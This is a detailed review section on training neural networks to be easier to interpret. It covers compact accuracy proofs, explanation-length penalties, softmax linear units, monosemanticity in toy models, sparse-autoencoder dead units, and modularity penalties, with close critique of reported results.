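A stricter kind of explanation is a mathematical proof that the network performs well. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. They differ only in their random training seed, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

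Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do this. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies whatever it attends to. They then turned this account into proofs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, and an argument that the bound holds for any network of this type. They measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

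| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" proof | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Trying all 16.8 million inputs requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof splits the network into its attention pattern, the copying step and a direct path around the head. Because of how attention averages its inputs, correct answers on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on the rest. Checking only those sequences takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

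The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. The attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last in the sequence, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case among them. This and similar worst-case shortcuts reduce the computation by a further factor of 16 but lower the guarantee to about 70%. Some versions also replace the table of attention scores with its single largest pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next. On networks this small, the replacement did not reduce the arithmetic (about 2²² operations), and the guarantee was 67.5%. The guarantees fall, even though the networks are no less accurate, because the proof has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much damage as possible, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*.

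Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues studied, shorter proofs tended to rest on more understanding of the network. They measure understanding by counting the values someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the proof's assumptions. The count is about 2³⁰ for trying every input, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. At the same proof length, the guarantee also tended to be tighter when the interpretation was more faithful, meaning that the single-pattern approximation fitted the network's attention scores more closely.

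The method fails when small errors pass through several steps. Replacing the table of attention scores with one pattern loses little. Simplifying each of the matrices that produce the table would save more work, but the proof then has to assume that their separate errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee becomes trivial. Gross and colleagues also could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they say the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

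Proof length is a doubtful training penalty for now, because one mathematical refinement in the table doubles the guaranteed accuracy of the same networks at about the same proof length. A network could therefore score badly because nobody had found the right refinement. The evidence on faithfulness suggests that training networks to bring their attention scores closer to a single pattern would be more practical, though Gross and colleagues only compare the variation that arose between random seeds.

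Compact proofs have made a little more progress as a way of grading explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects. It converts its own explanation of these networks and an earlier one into proofs, then uses the proofs' length and tightness to measure how complete each explanation is. It argues that previous accounts do not fully explain the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

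ARC supported the work by Gross and colleagues but considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including those nobody has any reason to expect. ARC prefers *heuristic explanations*, which assume that parts do not interact until someone points out that they do. For the same number-comparing model, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But the estimates can be wrong, and they have to change if someone finds structure the explanation missed.

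### Proposals to train a network and its explanation together

Researchers have used description length as a training objective, but only for small networks. They have used surprise accounting and proof length only to measure explanations of existing circuits and networks. Several pieces of alignment writing propose using explanations in training.

The most direct proposal, credited to Tao Lin in one entry of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, is a training loss equal to "the length of the shortest interpretability explanation" of what the model does. It is meant to help with *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. The reasoning is that a model with a shorter explanation is less likely to contain a simulation of a human, or that one could at least tell if it did. The entry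 does not specify how to find the shortest explanation or how much performance to give up.

Readers asked whether the proposal was just a preference for simpler programs. One reply was that a short program can need a long explanation. A few lines of code can compute a cryptographic hash (a scrambled summary) of the first 2,000 primes, but explaining why the hash has that particular value probably requires the whole calculation. The same discussion also produced an argument for the proposal, which is that an honest report should have a shorter explanation than a dishonest one, because it needs only the model's own concept of the thing in question, while a dishonest report needs that concept plus further processing. This argument is weaker if the model simulates a human, since the simulation may not need the model's concept at all.

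ARC proposes learning the explanation alongside the network. It would start with a general-purpose explanation that has adjustable parameters, then tune those parameters by gradient descent to reduce the total surprise while the network trains. The network's own training objective would stay the same, so this method would not push the network towards being easier to explain.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding explanations might be feasible. Suppose a search improves the network through a series of small changes, and a good explanation is available before each change. If updating the explanation never takes a larger change than updating the network did, then finding the explanation should be no harder than finding the network. The explanation could still have as many parameters as the network, far too many for a person to read. ARC accepts this because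 it wants explanations that a computer can use to check the network.

Even that limit on size is too optimistic. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how cells on a grid turn on and off, yet explaining a regularity may require describing a large and complicated pattern of cells. ARC therefore adopts a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the network. ARC has no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, but it has no clear counterexample either.

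None of these proposals penalises growth in explanation length while holding performance steady. ARC's step-by-step argument comes closest, since it compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network, but ARC only hopes that ordinary training will keep growth within the limit. A growth penalty would have to enforce that limit, and it would need a reliable estimate of explanation length after each update. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the network complicated in ways the estimate missed.

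ARC's more recent plans change the network's objective but don't penalise the length of explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes a plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss. He estimates a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

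A researcher at ARC describes the plan in more detail. ARC would watch for new structure as training adds it to the weights, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the network to lower the estimate. Watching from the start matters because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone who saw only the final weights might therefore be unable to recover the network's algorithm. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

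## Encouraging fewer active neurons: the softmax linear unit and its limits

Activation sparsity, in which most neurons stay silent on any one input, is a more modest goal than a short explanation of the whole network. Researchers hope that each neuron that does fire responds to a single concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pursued this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by changing the network's design, without adding a penalty to the loss. They worked on the neurons in MLP blocks, which had been the main obstacle to understanding language models. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models, despite a lot of effort.

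### How the softmax linear unit works

In many transformers, the function that each MLP neuron applies to its summed inputs (its activation function) is GeLU, which is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out near zero. GeLU treats every neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a softmax, which compares all the neurons in a layer:

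SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values for the whole layer, and SoLU stands for *softmax linear unit*. The softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, giving shares that add up to 1. Suppose four neurons have the values 4, 1, 4 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, so the shares are about 0.476 for each strong neuron and 0.024 for each weak one. Multiplying each value by its share gives roughly 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02, so the strong neurons keep almost half their value and the weak ones keep almost none.

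The same competition weakens a concept more when it is spread over several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, suppose concept A puts a value of 4 on one neuron, while concept B puts a value of 2 on each of four neurons. Both signals have a strength of 4, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. When A appears alone, SoLU leaves its neuron at 3.5. When B appears alone, SoLU cuts its four neurons to 0.44 each, for a total strength of 0.9. A's signal to the next layer is therefore about four times as strong as B's, which favors putting important concepts on single neurons during training.

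The SoLU formula allows two concepts to share one neuron. But later layers could distinguish them only by also using the activations of other neurons, and SoLU tends to suppress signals spread across several neurons.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that adding an extra *layer normalisation* after SoLU removed this drop. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, so the result always has the same overall size. With this addition, models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Their loss was usually within 0.01 of an ordinary model's, on totals of 1.6 to 3. SoLU models did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse on trivia questions. Training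 slowed by less than 1%.

### Rating the neurons

Three of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages containing its strongest activations. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of those activations.

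In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer model, they judged 33% and 42% interpretable, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

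The softmax may not account for all of the gain in smaller models. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU designs. The raters also had different standards. One, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, judged only about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. All three judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable.

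The interpretations of some neurons passed a better check than the quick ratings. In a one-layer SoLU model, one neuron fires on base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking letters and digits. Because the model is so shallow, researchers can also see directly how the neuron changes the prediction of the next token. It raises the probability of mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words, as it should if it detects base64. In larger models, Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

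Automated ratings also suggest that the activation function matters. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 writes an explanation of each neuron and a program scores it. Training models with different activation functions improved these scores. But a high average score doesn't show that a method has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features often scored about as well as features from trained transformers.

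The human ratings have a related weakness, because the raters saw only each neuron's strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can respond to one concept when it fires strongly and to many others when it fires weakly, and the measure is less reliable for networks designed to make the strong activations clean, as SoLU networks are. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked at examples across the full range of activation strengths in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic study that extracted features with a sparse autoencoder.

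### What the normalisation lets back in

The extra normalisation partly undoes SoLU's effect. In the eight-neuron example, concept A had a strength of 3.5 after SoLU and concept B had 0.9. After normalisation, both have a strength of 2.8, so the later layers receive B at full strength. A's neuron is at 2.6 and the others are slightly negative, while B's four neurons are at 1 and the other four are at −1.

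This happens because layer normalisation gives the same output if every value in the list is multiplied by the same positive number. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, so the normalisation cancels the division:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

where LN is the layer normalisation. A network that used x · eˣ in place of SoLU would make exactly the same predictions. The division changes only the intermediate values, and those are the values that the raters saw, because Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before the normalisation. Strong neurons still dominate weak ones within a single input, because eˣ grows so fast. What disappears is the suppression of a spread-out concept that appears without a strong competitor.

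Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that their networks contain two tiers of concepts. Those in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. The rest remain spread over many neurons as small activations, which the normalisation enlarges when nothing stronger is active. To test this, one author took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal and unblinded and covered only one neuron, although the authors had the same impression from browsing others.

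Elhage and colleagues originally added the normalisation because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. It may well have done so, which could explain some of the recovery in performance, but they now believe hidden superposition accounts for at least part of it. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out concepts and returned when the normalisation let them through, and they see this pattern as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. They did not measure how much of the performance depends on the hidden concepts.

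Pressure on one measure can thus move complexity somewhere the measure does not cover. The hybrid speech model with a path length of zero was an earlier example, since its predictions came from the part that nobody counted. Barez and colleagues describe another, called *feature absorption*, in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both would normally be active on "short", so training for sparsity can move the "starts with S" information into the "short" feature and leave the general one inactive on that word. This makes the autoencoder sparser, but "fires on words that start with S" no longer describes the general feature accurately. Barez and colleagues conclude that a local constraint may leave the incentive for superposition in place, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example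 by making its weights sparse.

SoLU makes it easier to find examples of what language models represent, and Elhage and colleagues regard it as an improvement for that reason. But it arguably makes it harder to rule out that a model represents a harmful concept, because the concept could be among the small activations, and the readable neurons may give a false impression that nothing is missing. SoLU also leaves the weights dense, so each readable neuron still connects to thousands of others. Elhage and colleagues point out that even if every neuron were readable, people would still lack an overall picture of a model with millions of them.

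### Reaching monosemantic neurons at the same loss

SoLU lowers performance when used without normalisation, which suggests that networks perform better when concepts can share neurons. But in some cases the sharing has no benefit. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studies small networks trained on data in which every concept is known. Each input has 512 possible features, and each feature is active with a probability of 1 in 64, so a typical input has eight active features. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original values. It has one layer of neurons, usually 1,024.

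Jermyn and colleagues score a neuron by presenting each of the 512 features alone at full strength, then dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.9. They call a neuron monosemantic only if it scores above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic and implemented an algorithm that Jermyn and colleagues could not work out. Training happened to reach this solution even though it was no better at the task.

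The monosemantic neurons shared a moderately negative *bias*, the constant added to a neuron's input, and this made it possible to produce them on purpose. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so faint interference from other features usually doesn't switch the neuron on. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias at about −1. At that setting no neuron fires, so the gradient is zero and training cannot begin. To fix this, they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons started to fire, then switched the decay off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a loss similar to before.

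An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well at its best setting. A stronger penalty hurt performance, and a weaker one left more polysemantic neurons. The negative starting bias avoids this trade-off because it changes only which solution training finds, not the training objective. However, its decay rate still has to be tuned, since biases that decay too quickly give polysemantic networks and biases that decay too slowly lengthen training.

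The result depends on having plenty of neurons. With more neurons than features, networks that started with negative biases had a slightly lower loss than the others. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher, which doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that the method doesn't raise the loss even when neurons are scarce. Under the superposition hypothesis, language models have fewer neurons than features. Widening the layers would help but takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

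The features also have to be rare for monosemantic neurons to form. When an average input contained about 128 active features, twice the number of available dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a second task, recovering absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but the negative bias alone no longer reliably produced such networks.

The score tests one feature at a time, although a typical input has eight, so it can miss a neuron that stays silent for each unrelated feature alone but fires when several occur together. Jermyn and colleagues reduce this worry by working out how the most monosemantic networks function. For example, when a feature has two neurons, the pair separates real occurrences of the feature from interference and then estimates its strength. Even these networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, which mostly adjust how confident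 the network is in its output. Jermyn and colleagues also tried adding SoLU, but abandoned the attempt without clear results because the networks behaved so differently.

### Dead units under extreme sparsity

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that reducing the number of active neurons too far makes interpretability collapse. They trained an image autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into ten numbers and then reconstructs it. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units to one of its internal layers and trained the two together. Over 50 passes through the data, they cut the number of units allowed to be active on each image from 500 to 50. They tried both top-k, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and an L1 penalty that grows during training.

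The images come from two artificial datasets. Those in dSprites are black-and-white shapes that vary in five known factors, such as size and position, and those in Shapes3D are coloured scenes that vary in six. Roy and colleagues call a unit *dead* if it fires on fewer than 0.1% of images. They call it *specialised* if its mutual information with at least one factor exceeds 0.5. Mutual information measures how much the unit's activity reveals about the factor. The table gives their results at the end of the cut, averaged over three runs.

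| Dataset | Method | Dead units | Specialised units | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Top-k | 34.4% | 1,188 | 0.017 |
| dSprites | L1 | 41.7% | 479 | 0.017 |
| Shapes3D | Top-k | 62.7% | 328 | 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 90.6% | 86 | 0.040 |

With 500 active units, only 1.2% of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. At the lowest setting, another 100 passes left the share of dead units at 34.7% on dSprites and lowered it to 59.8% on Shapes3D. Halving the threshold for counting a unit as dead barely changed the result either, so these units are unused.

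However, a dead unit is a poor sign of lost interpretability, because it takes no part in the computation and so doesn't need explaining. Roy and colleagues say that reconstruction error remained stable as units died, so the remaining units were enough to reconstruct the images. Under top-k, about 5,400 units stayed alive on dSprites, even though its images vary in only five ways.

The count of specialised units is closer to what matters, but it can misjudge units in both directions. A unit that tracks both shape and position passes the test despite being polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one precise thing can fail because it fires too rarely. For example, a unit that is on for 1% of images carries only about 0.08 bits of information, so it cannot reach 0.5 however cleanly it marks a single concept. Differences in how strongly it fires add little, because it is off for the other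 99%. When Roy and colleagues cut the active units from 500 to 50, the average unit's firing rate fell from about 6% of images to 0.6%. Many units would fail the test after such a cut even if each were perfectly monosemantic.

The paper also reports conflicting counts for dSprites. One table gives 1,188 specialised units with 50 active, as above. Another gives 1,188 with 500 active and 328 with 50, and that 328 matches the Shapes3D figure down to the margin of error. The extended training results fit the higher number for 50 active units. If that number is right, the paper does not establish whether or how far the count fell on dSprites when the number of active units was cut. On Shapes3D, the count dropped from 905 to 328, then rose by 82% during the extra training with 50 units still active, which looks more like slow adjustment than a permanent collapse.

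Roy and colleagues also call it a paradox that a standard measure of how neatly a representation separates the factors remained stable while units died. But that measure applies to the ten-number code, and the dead units are in the sparse autoencoder attached to a different layer, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to change together.

These experiments don't establish the fundamental limits that the title claims. Roy and colleagues tested one type of network with 68.6 million parameters, on two sets of artificial images, with a main training run of about half an hour. They say the dead rates differ from their earlier figures because they improved their methods for reviving units, which suggests that the rates depend on the training procedure. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of features can be dead in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder, and list several remedies, including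 restarting dead features using examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Roy and colleagues restarted units only when more than half were dead, so the final rate of 34.4% on dSprites was too low to trigger a restart.

Two datasets are also too few to show that collapse grows with the complexity of the data, and the experiments don't test sparse weights. They do support a narrower finding, that a tenfold cut in active units left much of this autoencoder's dictionary unused under both methods. Finding out whether interpretability suffered would require checking whether each unit still in use responds to a single thing.

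## Charging for long connections and for links between modules

Two networks with the same number of nonzero weights, and so the same L0 score, can be arranged very differently. In one, the neurons might form four separate groups that a person can study one at a time, while in the other every neuron might affect every other. Researchers call such groups *modules* or clusters, and have tried two main ways of producing them during training. One penalises long connections, so that neurons that work together end up close together. The other penalises weights between groups.

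### Brain-inspired modular training

Neurons in an artificial network have no positions. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor an L1 penalty. In a brain, by contrast, a long connection takes up space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this with *brain-inspired modular training* (BIMT). They place each layer's neurons in an evenly spaced row and stack the rows a fixed distance apart. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the gap between the rows. Training then minimises

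prediction loss + λ × sum of (length × |weight|)

with a similar, smaller charge for biases. If every connection had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

Suppose the rows are 0.5 apart and two connections each have a weight of 0.4. The first joins neurons directly opposite each other, so its length is 0.5 and it adds 0.2 to the sum. The second also crosses a horizontal distance of 1.5, so its length is 2 and it adds 0.8. An L1 penalty would add 0.4 for each. At λ = 0.1, the long connection has to lower the prediction loss by more than 0.08 to be worth keeping, and the short one by more than 0.02.

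Gradient descent can shrink the long connection's weight but can't move the neurons it joins. So every 200 training steps, the computer takes the neurons with the largest total weights and checks whether swapping each one's position with that of another neuron in its row would lower the penalty. If so, it makes the best swap. Both neurons keep all their connections, so the network still computes the same function. In the example, a swap that put the second connection's neurons opposite each other would cut its penalty from 0.8 to 0.2, but might lengthen other connections.

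### Structures and scores

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small tasks. Loss here is the average squared error.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with separate inputs | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Nested formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
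| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Regression in a small transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest, and the losses are small in absolute terms. However, the loss on the nested formula rose about elevenfold, and the network misclassified a third more digits.

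They compared BIMT with L1 alone on only one further task, a regression with the two outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. BIMT's loss was slightly higher than the plain network's but lower than L1's. When they deleted the smallest weights, BIMT also kept a lower loss than L1 with the same number of parameters left. The distance penalty without swaps did about as well as full BIMT in this test, so the swaps probably improved the drawing of the network more than they simplified the network.

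On the formulas, the networks' structure matched the mathematics. One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and it split into two parts with no visible link. Another had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one of its layers had three active neurons, one for each square. For the nested formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the root.

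The image network lost its connections to pixels at the edge of the picture, which are always blank, and the swaps moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. Its first layer still had 38 strong features, which Liu and colleagues describe only in general terms, as more than simple edge detectors.

The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. It received one example, x₁ and y₁ = w·x₁, and had to predict w·x for a new x. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation because it works against sparsity, and they restricted the swaps because every layer reads from the same residual stream. The trained network had few active neurons, but it encoded w, the most important quantity in the task, nonlinearly in pairs of neurons, so w could not be read from any single neuron.

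### A tidy drawing and an understood network

Swaps make the drawing tidier without changing the function, so a tidy drawing alone is not evidence of a simpler network. The drawings can also make a network look sparser than it is, because Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line of proportional thickness, and many of the lines are too thin to see. To find out whether those weights matter, someone has to delete them and test the network again.

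The layout also depends on chance. On modular addition, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, and the connections in the last part of the network came out quite different. The networks kept a similar tree-like shape, so that shape may reflect the task or the penalty, but the exact wiring is only one of many solutions.

Seeing modules in a network can also lead researchers to explanations that are too simple. The modular addition network has three modules, and removing one cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues suggest that the modules cooperate in something like a majority vote, but if each usually voted for the right answer, removing one would leave two correct votes and do little damage. It seems more likely that each module supplies partial evidence about every possible answer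 and that the network needs all three to pick one.

The permutation task is similar. The network combines reorderings of four objects and uses nine active neurons to represent each one. Mathematicians can represent the same reorderings as 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries. Liu and colleagues first present this match as exact agreement with an earlier theory of how networks learn such tasks. However, in an appendix, they test whether the nine neurons are a linear transformation of the matrices, and the best fit leaves 56% of the squared size of the neurons' values unexplained. They conclude that the network does something else, perhaps combining several representations.

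A module with a simple label can be complicated inside. One part of the formula network squares its input by computing roughly

−1.33x + 1.84 · s(1.53x), where s(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This expression gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, although both squares are 1. Liu and colleagues knew that the target was a square, but someone who didn't know the network's task would have to guess it from expressions like this one. The expression for the sine is longer.

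The imposed geometry is only part of the reason modules form, though. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) finds that noise during training, or an equivalent penalty, also makes networks modular when the problem is modular. When data were limited, those networks generalised beyond their training data much better than fully connected ones. A distance penalty probably reveals real structure when the task has separate parts, as Liu and colleagues' formulas do. It is less clear what the modules would mean in a language model, where nobody knows the right division in advance.

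*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether BIMT is useful for more than visualizing small networks. The study trains digit classifiers in five ways, including plain training, L1 and BIMT, and searches each for a circuit that detects closed loops. The search runs the network on a 3, replaces one activation at a time with its value from an 8, and keeps the neurons whose replacement brings the output closest to the output for the 8. Nainani reports that BIMT gave better and sparser circuits than the alternatives and that the search was faster. But an 8 differs from a 3 mainly by strokes on its left side, so the selected neurons might detect those strokes rather than closed loops in general.

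Inspecting drawings by eye also becomes impractical as networks grow. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods to extract the modules and work out what they do.

### Penalising links between clusters

Training produces some clustering even without a penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruned networks often split into clusters more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, but remained "rather monolithic". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) added a penalty that made MLPs easier to split, with little loss of accuracy.

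Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, applied the idea to circuits. A larger team revised the method and tested more models in a second paper, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). The later version defines *clusterability* as

C = squared weights inside clusters / all squared weights

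and training minimises prediction loss − λC. If a layer has one weight of 3 inside a cluster and one of 1 between clusters, C is 9/10. The 2024 version used the plain weights, so positive and negative ones could cancel out. Squaring fixes this, but C is still a ratio, so training can raise it without removing any links. Increasing the inside weight from 3 to 30 raises C to 0.999 and leaves the other weight at 1.

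Randomly dividing neurons into four equal clusters gives a C of about 0.25. In an ordinary image network, an algorithm that searched for the best two clusters reached a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues therefore divide each layer into four equal, arbitrary blocks and use the penalty to separate them. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two more passes through the training data with the penalty raised C from 0.24 to 0.97.

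Circuit size here is the fraction of the network's parameters that remain after pruning its weights for one class of image at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. On handwritten digits, they had between 8% and 68% more, depending on the digit.

Golechha and colleagues argue that this reduction reflects a reorganisation of the network, because only 1,024 of its 271,424 parameters link different clusters. That count appears to be wrong, since a layer of 64 × 64 weights in four equal blocks has 1,024 weights inside the blocks and 3,072 between them. The comparison with the whole network is also misleading, because every circuit contains less than 1% of the network's weights, or fewer than about 2,700. The penalised weights outnumber those in any complete circuit, so shrinking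 them could account for much of the reduction. Golechha and colleagues compare only with unpenalised networks, but a network with an L1 penalty and the same accuracy would also have been a useful baseline.

### Smaller circuits without specialised modules

The 2024 paper also reports that clusters specialise. For some classes, accuracy was good with only one of the four clusters on, and collapsed when only that cluster was off. The 2025 paper repeats the test on arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network and finds that they specialise too, so the specialisation cannot be attributed to the penalty. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025.

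The results for language models are no better. After further training on chemistry questions, the clusters of a Gemma model hardly specialised in particular kinds of question, with or without the penalty. For GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues interpret the same chart in opposite ways. In the main text, they write that usually only one or two clusters of the modular model can each handle an example on its own, but in the appendix they write that for many examples three clusters can.

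The effect on performance seems to depend on the task. A one-layer transformer with every component fully clustered still solved modular addition completely, and it appeared to learn the same algorithm as an ordinary network. The clustered image networks performed about as well as the originals. The modular Gemma performed worse than the ordinary one, although the paper's conclusion mentions no overall decrease for the models it investigated.

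Golechha and colleagues suggest that their penalty may work at the wrong level of detail. There may also be no single correct set of modules. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared methods that group neurons by their relation to the inputs with methods that group them by their relation to the outputs. The two kinds of methods produced largely different groups.

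### Making modules compete

A newer approach penalises how the network uses its modules instead of penalising its weights. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divide a layer into four groups of neurons. For each image, they keep the group with the strongest total activation and set the others to zero. This resembles a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, but here the choice depends directly on the activations.

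The penalty has two parts. One encourages the network to choose a group confidently for each image, and the other encourages it to use all the groups equally often. Without the second part, a group chosen slightly more often could receive more training and eventually take over. Only the ordinary classification loss uses the image labels.

Rossigneux and Haroun compare this with an ordinary network and with Golechha and colleagues' penalty. They measure how much the strongest group reveals about an image's class, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 1.39 when there are four groups.

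| Training | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Class information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Both penalties lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100, while the differences on CIFAR-100 were within the variation between runs. The competing groups were far more informative about class. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

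A second test gave less clear results. Rossigneux and Haroun switch off each group and compare the drop in accuracy on the classes that usually select it with the drop on all other classes. In the layer used for the table, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competition, 10.6 in the ordinary network and 21.9 with the clusterability penalty. Competition therefore made the groups no more specific to their own classes than those of the ordinary network. One layer later, competition gave the largest difference, 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network and 13.9 with the clusterability penalty. It also divided the classes almost evenly among the groups, whereas the clusterability penalty left most groups with one or two classes.

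Even a module that responds only to dogs is hard to explain. In these networks it has about 128 densely connected neurons, and knowing which images activate it does not show how it tells one breed from another. Rossigneux and Haroun also divide only one to three layers of each network into modules, which they say is not enough to recover complete circuits.

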